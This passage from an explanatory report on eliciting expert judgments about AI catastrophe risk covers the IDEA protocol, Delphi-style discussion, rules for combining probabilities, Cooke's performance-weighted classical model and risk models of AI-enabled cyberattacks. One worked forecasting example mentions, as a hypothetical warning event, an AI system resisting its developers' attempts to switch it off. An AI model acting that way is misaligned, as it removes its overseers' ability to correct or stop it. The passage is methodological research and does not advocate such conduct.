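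Before the main study, the team tested the questionnaire on six experts from AI research, policy and industry. They thought aloud as they completed the whole survey, so the team could hear how they understood each question. They objected to the $10 billion threshold for catastrophic financial loss, which the team then raised. They also found it artificial to rank more than a few top concerns. They understood "pragmatic mitigations" as intended, to mean realistic measures in the near future. However, the later comments show that people can agree that measures should be realistic and still have different measures in mind.

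Six testers will also miss many problems by chance. If one panellist in ten misreads a question, the probability that at least one of six testers does so is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47, or 47%

A think-aloud test is good at finding mistakes that most people make. To find rarer ones, organisers can ask everyone in the main survey to write a sentence describing the event they are rating.

### The IDEA protocol

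The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") adds a discussion to the Delphi method. Researchers developed it after the Australian government asked for help with decisions about pests and diseases. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, explains how to run it. In AI, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* uses it to estimate the risk of cyberattacks.

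In the first stage, panellists investigate the question and answer it privately. They may consult anyone except one another. Hemming and colleagues advise organisers to hold back background data until after this stage if they can, because panellists tend to stay close to any number they have seen, even an irrelevant one.

For a quantity, such as the number of hospitals that cyberattacks will force to cancel operations next year, each panellist gives four answers:

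1. The lowest realistic number
2. The highest realistic number
3. A best guess
4. How confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between the first two

Panellists give the extremes first so that they consider how the number could turn out very low or very high before settling on a best guess. Confidence starts at 50% because anyone less sure than that is saying the truth probably lies outside their own range.

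Panellists choose different confidence levels, so the organisers convert all the ranges to the same level, usually 80% or 90%, before comparing them. If L, B and U are the lowest number, best guess and highest number, C is the panellist's confidence and S is the common level, then

new lower limit = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper limit = B + (U − B) × S/C

If a panellist says 10 to 50 hospitals, with a best guess of 20 and 60% confidence, stretching the range to 80% confidence gives about 7 to 60. This method is crude, but panellists can correct the new range in the second round if it misrepresents their views. Hemming and colleagues cite research in which people were less overconfident when they chose their own confidence level than when they were asked for a fixed one, such as 80%. For the probability of a single event, the protocol drops the fourth question, since few people can say how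 confident they are in a probability.

In the second stage, panellists see a chart of everyone's answers under code names and discuss them in a meeting, by telephone or in writing. The facilitator picks out contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value so high or so low. The group does not have to agree at any point. After the discussion, each panellist gives a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these mathematically.

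The guide illustrates this with a question about how many crown-of-thorns starfish, which eat coral, surveyors would see in an average two-minute tow on part of Australia's Great Barrier Reef. In one group, all but one participant gave a best guess of 0.5 or less, but the other guess was so high that the group's average was 10.16. After the discussion, three people, including the outlier, revised their answers, and the average fell to 0.32. The surveyors later found an average of 0.14.

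Some of the other errors on this question were just as simple. One participant corrected a mistaken estimate of 60 to 0.6, and another had thought the reef was near a different town. Organisers who saw only the numbers might have mistaken these errors for differences of scientific opinion.

### Anonymous comments or live discussion

Anonymous comments let a junior panellist contradict a famous one without embarrassment. They also leave a written record and cost little, even with hundreds of people in different time zones. But a puzzling comment may go unexplained, and panellists who write nothing leave their reasoning unknown. In a live discussion, someone can ask "Did you include attacks?" and get an answer in seconds. Hemming and colleagues add that people are more likely to accept the results of a workshop they attended, though bringing everyone together can be expensive.

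Each format also has its own ways of distorting the answers:

| Problem | In written rounds | In live discussion | What organisers can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant speakers | Anonymity hides rank, but long, confident comments may still get the most attention | Senior or talkative people decide what the group discusses | Call on people in random order |
| Anchoring | Panellists stay close to their own first answer or the group's average | The first number spoken aloud becomes the starting point | Collect private answers first and use a blank form for the second round |
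| Pressure to agree | Panellists at the extremes move inwards without a reason | The same happens, and colleagues are watching | Say that agreement is not the aim, and ask for a reason for each change |
| Fatigue | People skip the comments or drop out | The last questions get less thought | Ask fewer questions |

Deferring to senior people in a workshop may not make its answers more accurate. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Expert Status and Performance*, using six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do on factual questions in their own fields. People's ratings of themselves agreed closely with their peers' ratings of them, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94, even in workshops where most people had only just met. But the ratings were a poor guide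 to accuracy. The relationship was not statistically significant in any workshop, and the most highly regarded person often did worse than the group's average after discussion.

To limit fatigue, Hemming and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. The MIT panellists worked remotely over three months but had far more to do. For each risk within their expertise, they had to give ten numbers for severity (five levels in each of two scenarios) and 28 ratings of vulnerability and responsibility. The average panellist claimed expertise in about eight risks, so had to give roughly 300 numbers before any comments or revisions. Saeri and colleagues say that dividing the risks more finely would have overburdened the panel.

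### Sceptics and worriers argue for eight weeks

Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree, might settle disputes that their Delphi rounds could not. The Forecasting Research Institute had already tried this in April and May 2023, in the small study that followed its 2022 tournament. Eleven participants (nine superforecasters and two specialists) were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 who were concerned about it were all specialists, whom the organisers found through Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the effective altruism movement.

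Over eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Their views barely moved:

| Group | Median chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's median fell by a fifth and the sceptics' rose by a fifth, so the concerned group's figure went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their minds. This is a harder case than most panels would face, because the organisers had chosen people who already disagreed strongly.

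The project was more successful at explaining the disagreement. Both groups expected very capable AI by 2100, but they disagreed about what would happen afterwards. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived, and thought people would be in a similar position once AI was much more capable than humans. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

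The institute thinks the groups understood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader of the institute's summary was less convinced. This reader said the sceptics' account of the concerned group's view left out the first point that group made in its own defence, which was that human survival requires many things to go right.

The list of disagreements is more useful to anyone running a panel than the two medians, 0.12% and 20%. Averaging them would hide a dispute about whether a dangerous transition takes decades or centuries, and a government might want to prepare for both.

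### Asking what would change a panellist's mind

Organisers can also ask panellists privately what their estimates depend on. For *Conditional Trees*, another Forecasting Research Institute project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, by 2100. The interviewer then asked for events that would change this estimate substantially and had at least a 10% chance of happening.

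The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with clear resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen. The team used these estimates to calculate how informative each question was, meaning how much a forecaster could expect to learn from the outcome.

A simplified example shows how this works. A panellist puts extinction at 2% and sees a 10% chance of some warning event, such as an AI system resisting its developers' attempts to switch it off. If it happens, the panellist's estimate will rise to 11%, and if not, it will fall to 1%. These figures are consistent, because

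0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

The estimate has a 10% chance of moving by nine points and a 90% chance of moving by one, so the expected change is 1.8 points. A much more shocking event might raise the estimate to 50% but have only a one-in-a-thousand chance. The expected change would then be about 0.1 points, so the panellist would probably learn very little by waiting for it.

The interviews produced questions that were generally more informative than popular existing ones. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with the ten AI questions that had attracted the most forecasters on two public forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

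The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, was still only about 6% as informative as knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. In this small sample, superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while specialists also valued questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI with human goals. The sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration differed similarly. The same news may therefore change the forecasts of only half a panel.

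These results describe how far people expect their views to move, and nobody yet knows whether they will move that far. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking as the questions start to resolve in 2030. They also admit that their method takes a lot of work, and recommend writing only one or two questions per interview in future.

### Does discussion make estimates more accurate?

In all six workshops run by Burgman and colleagues, participants' answers were on average closer to the truth after they saw and discussed one another's estimates. In one workshop, several of the most experienced people improved a great deal once they clarified the questions and heard other opinions.

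A later test gave more mixed results. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people 14 questions about the Great Barrier Reef, including the one about starfish. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups and ran the exercise over five weeks by email, telephone and electronic forms. They then waited for scientists to collect the data, which let them score 13 of the questions.

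Of the 58 people who stayed for the second round, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. Six of the eight groups also improved. But individuals' changes typically made their answers better only about two times in three, and changes to a group's average made it better only 52% of the time. The groups still gained overall because their improvements were larger than their losses.

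Averaging people's answers reduced error more than discussion did. Before discussion, the median individual scored 0.042 on the study's measure of error, and the median group average scored about 0.032. Discussion lowered the group score to 0.027. A team with time for only one round would get most of the benefit by averaging private answers from several people.

Hemming and colleagues saw little sign that participants gave in to the group. Most were reluctant to change their answers, and typically revised only three of their 13 best guesses. Two questions turned out to be ambiguous, even though the agencies that collect the data had checked them. The facilitator clarified both between rounds, so part of the improvement came from better questions.

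None of this proves that discussion itself makes people more accurate, because people may improve just by thinking again, and neither study had a comparison group that simply answered twice. In two of Burgman and colleagues' workshops, half the participants saw the others' answers without discussing them, and leaving these people out made no important difference to the results. This hints that seeing the answers may account for much of the improvement, but it is not a direct comparison of the two halves. The practical guide by Hemming and colleagues cites research by Hanea and colleagues in which adding a discussion to a standard Delphi process improved accuracy.

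All these studies used questions whose answers somebody could look up or would soon measure. Discussion helped most when it corrected a plain mistake, and panels on AI catastrophe probably make such mistakes too. We don't know whether discussion also helps people judge an event without precedent.

A panel can converge without becoming more accurate. Suppose three panellists estimate the risk of the same event at 2%, 10% and 30%, and the true risk is 3%. Their average is 14%. After a discussion, each moves halfway towards that average, to 8%, 12% and 22%. The range of their answers has halved, but the average is still 11 points too high. Organisers might describe this as "growing consensus" even though nobody had learned anything. They should therefore report changes in spread and accuracy separately, and measure accuracy with seed questions. With a large panel, they could also randomly assign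 half the members to reconsider their answers alone, which would show what discussion adds.

### An agenda for one question

This plan combines the IDEA protocol with lessons from the AI studies. It suits six to 12 panellists, a facilitator and a note-taker. Each question takes about 90 minutes, so a full day covers four or five. Organisers should therefore reserve the plan for questions where panellists disagree most or where the answer matters most to a decision.

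| Time | What happens | What the note-taker keeps |
|---|---|---|
| The week before | Panellists privately give a lowest, highest and best estimate, and describe the AI system, users, safeguards and victims they have in mind | First estimates and assumptions, under code names |
| 0–10 minutes | The facilitator shows all the answers without names | The chart |
| 10–30 minutes | Panellists compare assumptions and agree on one setting, without defending their numbers | The revised question |
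| 30–35 minutes | Panellists privately estimate again for the agreed setting | Second estimates |
| 35–65 minutes | The facilitator asks for the best case for a low figure and for a high one, calling on people in random order | Evidence and arguments on each side |
| 65–75 minutes | Panellists say what they would need to see in the next two years to change their minds | Possible forecasting questions |
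| 75–90 minutes | On a blank form, panellists privately give a final estimate and a reason for any change, and anyone who disagrees with the group writes a dissent | Final estimates, reasons and dissents |

The extra estimate after half an hour separates misunderstanding from disagreement. If the answers converge by then, the panellists had been picturing different events. If they converge only at the end, the panellists changed their answers because of either the arguments or the pressure to agree, and their written reasons may help show which.

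For the question about blackouts, the finished record might read:

The revised question was "What is the probability that, by the end of 2030, a fault in AI software or an attack using AI will cut off power to at least a million homes in Europe, given the safeguards already planned?" Before the meeting, the best estimates from experts A, B and C were 2%, 10% and 30%. A had left out attacks, B had assumed no new safeguards, and C had counted blackouts affecting 100,000 homes. Once they agreed on the setting, their estimates were 7%, 8% and 9%. A then went down to 6% after hearing how quickly operators can switch to manual control, and the other two kept their estimates. C recorded a dissent: "Two of the companies I work with take more than a year to install security updates. I would go below 5% only if an independent audit found that most companies take less than a month."

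## Combining the answers into one figure

Suppose five panellists put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%. The organisers could report 9.3%, 1% or 1.7% as the panel's answer, depending on how they combine the five. The last two columns show how each result would move if one panellist had answered differently.

| Rule | Result | If the highest answer were 80% | If the lowest answer were 0.0001% |
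|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 9.3% | 17.3% | 9.3% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% | 2.5% | 0.4% |

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 40% means odds of 0.4/0.6, or 0.667. To take the geometric mean of five odds, multiply them together and find the fifth root:

(0.001001 × 0.005025 × 0.010101 × 0.052632 × 0.666667)^(1/5) = 0.01779

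Then turn the result back into a probability:

0.01779 / 1.01779 = 0.0175, or about 1.7%

### What each rule assumes

The mean is the right figure if one of the five panellists has the correct view and nobody can tell which. The most worried panellist's estimate of 40%, given a one-in-five chance of being right, contributes eight of the mean's 9.3 percentage points. A government preparing for the worst may want to count that possibility. But if the panellist misread the question, nearly all of the mean comes from that error.

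The median protects against such mistakes because it ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. The two most worried panellists could both say 90% and the median would still be 1%. That is a weakness if those two know something the others don't. The median is also unstable when a panel splits into two camps of similar size, since one extra member can move it from one camp's answers to the other's.

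The geometric mean of odds measures differences between estimates as ratios. Going from 0.1% to 1% counts about as much as going from 1% to 9%, because both multiply the odds by roughly ten. This suits a panel whose members are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The method is weakest with very low probabilities, which people are worst at estimating. A panellist who writes 0.0001% to mean "basically never" can cut the result by three quarters, and a single answer of zero reduces it to zero.

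Another advantage of geometric averaging is that it gives the same result whether the organisers update the panellists' answers on new evidence before or after combining them. Colson and Cooke (2017) mention this property, called "externally Bayesian", in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. If new evidence multiplies every panellist's odds by ten, the geometric mean of odds gives 15% in either order. The ordinary mean gives 27% if the organisers update the five answers first and 51% if they combine them first.

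Organisers should average the experts' odds, using the geometric mean, rather than their probabilities. Colson and Cooke give the example of two experts who say 1% and 99%. The geometric mean of those probabilities is just under 10%, and so is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the event won't happen, so the two add up to less than 20% instead of 100%. The geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 50%, as it should.

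None of these rules removes an error that the whole panel shares.

### Averaging ranges

Panellists who estimate a quantity usually give a range. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calls it a common and rather severe mistake to combine these ranges by averaging their ends. If one expert is 90% sure that a value lies between 0 and 1, and another that it lies between 10 and 11, the averaged range runs from 5 to 6, where neither expert expects the value to be. The alternative is to average the probabilities the experts give to each possible value, which produces a wide distribution that covers both ranges.

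The method of combining answers also affects the best guess. In one American study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, averaged best guesses typically missed by 1.46 times as much as the medians of equally weighted combined distributions.

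### Publishing all the answers

The MIT study by Saeri and colleagues reported means, while the LEAP panel reports medians. For the five answers above, the mean is nine times the median. Neither figure alone shows how far apart the five panellists were.

In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) concludes from studies with known answers that how closely experts agree does not predict how well their panel performs. In the same data, experts' percentage errors are very fat-tailed, meaning a few are enormous, so an average may not stabilize as the panel grows.

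The safest approach is to list every answer without names, followed by the summary figures, as in "The five answers were 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40% (median 1%, mean 9.3%)." A larger panel can publish a chart with one dot per person, coloured by profession.

### Cooke's classical model

All three rules give each panellist equal weight. In the late 1980s, Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. It is called the classical model because it resembles classical hypothesis testing.

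The test consists of seed questions, which the experts answer before the target questions that the study is about. A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, for instance, asked nine experts about commercial fish catches and spending on angling in 2006, before the government had published the figures. Colson and Cooke (2018) write in *Expert Elicitation* that seed questions should come from the experts' own field and closely resemble the target questions. General-knowledge questions are unsuitable because experts answer them no better than other people do, and their scores don't predict how well they judge matters in their field.

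For each question, an expert gives a median and a 90% interval, with a 5% chance that the true value lies below the interval and a 5% chance that it lies above. A perfectly calibrated expert's intervals should miss the true value about one time in ten. Over ten questions, such an expert will by chance miss three or more 7% of the time, four or more 1% of the time, five or more 0.2% of the time, and six or more about 0.015% of the time.

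The full calibration score also takes into account where the answers fall. The expert's three numbers divide the possible values into four bands, which should catch 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If p is one of these expected shares, s is the share that the band really caught and N is the number of seed questions, the test statistic is

T = 2N × the sum over the four bands of s ln(s/p)

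An empty band adds zero to T. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance. Analysts read this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

### A worked example

Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions about percentages and, to keep the arithmetic short, each gives the same three numbers every time. Expert A is cautious and says 20, 50 and 80. Expert B is confident and says 40, 50 and 60. The true answers are 25, 31, 37, 43, 48, 52, 57, 66, 74 and 88, so A's intervals contain nine of them and B's contain four.

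| Where the true answer falls | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low number | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Between the low number and the median | 4.5 | 5 | 2 |
| Between the median and the high number | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the high number | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

For A, T = 20 × [0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.45) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.05)] = 1.5, which gives a calibration score of 0.68. For B, T is 15.0 and the score is 0.0018, or 0.18%. This is higher than the 0.015% for six misses because a test with four bands allows more chance variation than a count of hits and misses. If all six of B's misses had been on the same side, the score would have been about 50 times lower.

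An expert could earn a good calibration score with intervals so wide that they are useless, so Cooke added an information score, which rewards narrow ones. It compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over a background range. If r is the fraction of that range that a band covers, the score for one question is

the sum over the four bands of p ln(p/r)

and the analysts average this over all the questions. With a background range of 0 to 100, A's bands cover 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of it, for a score of 0.23. B's cover 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, for a score of 1.15. In a real study, the range for each question is the smallest that contains the true answer and every expert's numbers, plus a tenth at each end.

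The product of the two scores determines the weights:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.68 | 0.0018 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.155 | 0.0021 |
| Weight with no cut-off | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 | 100% | 0% |

B's answers are five times as informative, but A's calibration score is nearly 400 times as high, so A gets almost all the weight. Cooke designed the scores this way so that nobody can make up for poor calibration by giving precise answers.

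The last step is to set a cut-off for the calibration score, below which experts get no weight. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, explains that a cut-off is needed for experts to get their best long-run score by stating what they really believe. The theory does not fix its level, so analysts choose the one that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. The cut-off makes little difference here. If A gives a disaster a 2% chance and B gives it 20%, equal weights produce 11%, while the performance weights produce 2.2% without the cut-off and 2% with it.

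Real panels can be just as lopsided. In the Great Lakes study, calibration scores ranged from 0.45 down to about two in a billion, and two of the nine experts received all the weight, split 65% to 35%. Combining the answers with these weights gave a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for equal weights, though the median estimates of the damage were similar. The main practical difference was in the ranges, which were 34% wider on average with equal weights. Across 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, Colson and Cooke found that only 87 of 320 established specialists had calibration scores above 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

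### Do the weights work on new questions?

Performance weighting beat equal weighting on the questions used to set the weights in all but one or two of those 33 studies, depending on the version of the method. That proves little, since the weights favour whoever happened to do well on those questions. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method would do on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

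The ideal check would be to wait for the answers to the target questions, but people mostly use expert judgment when those answers will not become available. Colson and Cooke report that later observations exist for only two of 45 older studies and for none of the 33 newer ones. Researchers have therefore relied on cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest.

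Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights, and later illustrated the point with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and the other 20%. After five heads and five tails they have done equally well, so they get equal weight and together give tails a 50% chance. If one tail is removed, the remaining nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combination gives only a 32% chance to the tail it has to predict. Likewise, if a head is removed, the combination gives heads only 32%.

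Cooke instead split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) also reviews a much larger exercise in which Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the questions because weights based on fewer are unstable. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later extended Colson and Cooke's analysis to 49 studies.

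| Test | Comparisons | Performance weights better |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen, one question removed at a time | 14 | 9 (64%) |
| Cooke, half predicting half | 26 | 20 (77%) |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, every split | 62 | 45 (73%) |
| Colson and Cooke, 80% predicting 20% | 33 | 26 (79%) |
| Cooke and colleagues, 80% predicting 20% | 49 | 42 (86%) |

If the two kinds of weighting were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins out of 33 would be 0.001, and the chance of 42 or more out of 49 would be about two in ten million. The 49 studies include the 33, so the tests are not five separate confirmations.

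The advantage of performance weights comes from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, their average calibration score on new questions was lower, at 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. But they scored higher on information, which rewards narrower ranges, and the product of the two scores was typically 1.63 times as high. Someone who cares only about whether a range contains the truth might reasonably prefer equal weights.

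Cooke invented the method and is an author of most of the favourable analyses, which also use the method's own scoring system to evaluate it. Lin and Cheng removed one question at a time, as Clemen did. They found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies, and then no significant difference in a larger set of 40. Colson and Cooke object that Lin and Cheng's figures don't match those from the standard software.

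Cooke and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't require splitting the questions. They shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert had a random mix of real experts' answers. If differences between experts were only luck, the real panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Chance alone would produce two or three such cases. Some experts are better at this than others, although the team estimates that in about a fifth of panels the differences may be only noise.

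Knowing that experts differ is easier than measuring their differences in one panel. A study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When the team set the weights using 13 of the questions, seven experts each went from getting none of the weight to getting all of it, depending on which three questions were left out.

### Can the method carry over to AI?

None of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed was about AI, but seed questions for an AI panel would be easy to find, and their answers would arrive within months. Organisers could ask for the best score on a named coding test next June, the number of software flaws that a public database will record this year, or the share of companies that will report using AI in a forthcoming official survey.

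Many of these answers depend on how fast AI improves, which weakens the test. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, shows that when seed questions share a common driver, one surprise can make a well-calibrated expert miss several at once. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold that should reject 5%. In three social-science studies with related questions, 18 to 21 seed questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25 in Calleo's model, even an unlimited number of them carries no more information than about 15 independent questions. An AI panel should therefore include questions about regulation, crime reports or hospital computer failures as well as test scores.

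The accuracy of an estimate may depend more on the question than on which expert answers it. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, examined where the true answers fell within each expert's distribution in the ice-sheet study. Differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts explained less than 2%. Experts tended to be wrong on the same questions, so changing their weights does little to correct the errors.

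Ten seed questions can show whether an expert's 90% intervals are about the right width, but for rare catastrophes they show almost nothing about whether events to which the expert gives a one-in-a-thousand chance happen that often. Skill at predicting next year's test scores may also have little to do with skill at judging the chance of human extinction by 2100, and nobody has yet shown a link. Colson and Cooke themselves say that the method suits things that are measurable in principle, such as how toxic a new substance is to people. They add, citing Morgan, that expertise in prediction may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on behaviour, as an AI catastrophe would. Lorenz and Fritz, who tested panels of language models on questions about cyberattacks, treat accuracy on checkable questions as a test that any reliable estimator must pass. Passing it doesn't prove that the estimates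 for uncheckable questions are right.

Weighting is still worthwhile when the seed questions are close to the target question. For example, a panel estimating how many European hospitals will cancel operations because of cyberattacks in 2028 could be tested on last year's unpublished attack figures, recovery times and the speed of security updates, which all draw on the same knowledge. The organisers would need at least ten seed questions, and preferably more. Cooke calculated that an expert whose 90% intervals contain only 60% of the true answers will outscore a perfectly calibrated one 24% of the time with five questions and 14% of the time with ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports a similar benefit from longer tests for a panel of language models. Cooke's weights raised the panel's accuracy on exam questions to 85.9%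 with five seed questions per subject, and to 87.4% with 50.

Performance weighting also depends on having at least one good panellist. In the 33 studies, it typically raised the product of the two scores by 54% on new questions when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.05, and by only 14% otherwise. The organisers should set aside some seed questions to check whether performance weights beat equal weights for their own panel, and publish both results.

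For extinction by 2100, no seed question is similar enough to the target question to justify giving one panellist 65% of the weight and another none. The organisers can still use a short test to find panellists who misunderstand intervals or probabilities, and train them before the main questions. They can then publish the unweighted answers with each panellist's test results, under code names, so that readers can see whether the people who said 0.1% did better on the test than the one who said 40%.

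## Building a risk estimate from judgments and data

Weighting panellists by their accuracy does not help much if the question is too broad for any of them to answer well. A specialist who gives a disaster a 2% chance has combined guesses about attackers, technology and victims, and a reader who sees only the 2% can't tell which guess to doubt. Organisers can instead split the risk into steps, estimate each from records or tests where they exist, and ask experts only for the rest. The result is a risk model, a chain of steps from cause to harm with a number for each.

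For comparison, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a panel that judged a risk as a whole. The median estimate from its 46 specialists was a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI systems gained several hypothetical abilities. These two figures don't show whether AI would lead more people to try to cause an epidemic or help more of them succeed, and a government might respond differently to each.

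### The basic formula

For harm that people cause deliberately, the usual formula is

expected harm a year = attempts a year × probability of success × harm per success

Analysts calculate it once without AI and once with it. These are invented figures for cyberattacks that shut down hospitals:

| | Without AI | With AI | Evidence for the first column | Evidence for the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
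| Attempts a year | 200 | 300 | Police and insurance records | Experts |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | Incident reports | Experts, helped by tests of AI systems |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2.5 million | Hospital accounts | Experts |
| Expected harm a year | $20 million | $60 million | | |

AI adds $40 million a year here, tripling the total from $20 million to $60 million. The increase is the combined effect of 1.5 times as many attempts, a success rate 1.6 times as high and 1.25 times as much harm per successful attempt.

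Data can later replace some of the experts' judgment. Suppose the panel's 8% deserves as much weight as a record of 50 attempts, four of them successful. Investigators then record 200 attacks in which criminals used AI, and 30 succeed. The new estimate is

(4 + 30) / (50 + 200) = 13.6%

and the panel's opinion now accounts for only a fifth of the weight. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) recommends Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities, partly because analysts can update them in this way. Some fields have much less data to update with. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cybersecurity panels can draw on decades of incident records, while panels on biological weapons have to supply most of the important numbers themselves.

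Analysts can also split the probability that an attack succeeds into steps. If attackers get into a hospital's network 40% of the time, reach the important computers in 50% of those cases, and disable them in 40% of those, the overall chance is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 8%. Each figure has to assume that the attackers have completed the earlier steps, since a group skilled enough to get in is also more likely to get further. Small errors can build up over a long chain. If the true chance of success is 80% at each of ten steps, the overall chance is 11%, but a panel that estimates 90% at each step will get 35%, more than three times the true figure.

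### Which uncertainty matters most

Now give each factor in the "with AI" column a range that the experts are 90% sure contains the true value:

| | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 300 | 200 to 450 |
| Probability of success | 8% | 4% to 16% |
| Harm per success | $2.5 million | $0.25 million to $25 million |
| Expected harm a year | $60 million | About $5 million to $690 million |

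Multiplying the three lowest values gives $2 million and multiplying the three highest gives $1.8 billion, but that range is too wide if the errors are independent, because all three are unlikely to be far off in the same direction. The ranges run from the best guess divided by k to the best guess multiplied by k, where k is 1.5 for attempts, 2 for success and 10 for harm. If the errors follow a bell curve on a ratio scale, the k for the total is

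exp √[(ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 10)²] = 11.5

Uncertainty about the harm per success accounts for nearly all of the width of this range. If the organisers knew the exact number of attempts and the exact success rate, the range would narrow only to between $6 million and $600 million. If they instead knew the harm per success to within a factor of three, it would narrow to between $15 million and $234 million. They should therefore spend their next month on hospital accounts, even though AI changes the harm per success less than it changes the number of attempts or the success rate.

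A wider range also raises the mean. Under the same assumptions, the mean of the possible totals is $180 million, three times the best guess of $60 million, because the high totals lie much further above the best guess than the low ones lie below it. Knowing the harm to within a factor of three would reduce the mean to $84 million without changing the best guess.

### SaferAI's method

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which builds one such model, notes that few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm. The research organisation SaferAI set out a general procedure in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* divides it into six steps:

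1. **Choose scenarios.** The team combines types of attacker, target and attack. In cybersecurity this produces 560 combinations, and the team keeps a few that are plausible, have happened before or are likely to become worse with AI.
2. **Build a model of each scenario.** The model has four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The team splits success into stages, using a public catalogue of attackers' tactics.
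3. **Set the baseline.** Historical data and case studies supply values for a world without AI, and a specialist reviews them. To see whether a reviewer would notice mistakes, the team falsified three of the 12 probabilities it sent to one specialist, who objected to all three.
4. **Choose indicators of AI capability.** These are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Trials that measure uplift, meaning how much more people can achieve with an AI system, would be closer to real use, but they are expensive and soon out of date.
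5. **Ask experts how each score changes each factor.** Panellists see about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task they assume that it is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve, and estimate the factor for attackers who have that system. They follow the IDEA protocol.
6. **Simulate the total.** A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges and calculates the total, then repeats this many times.

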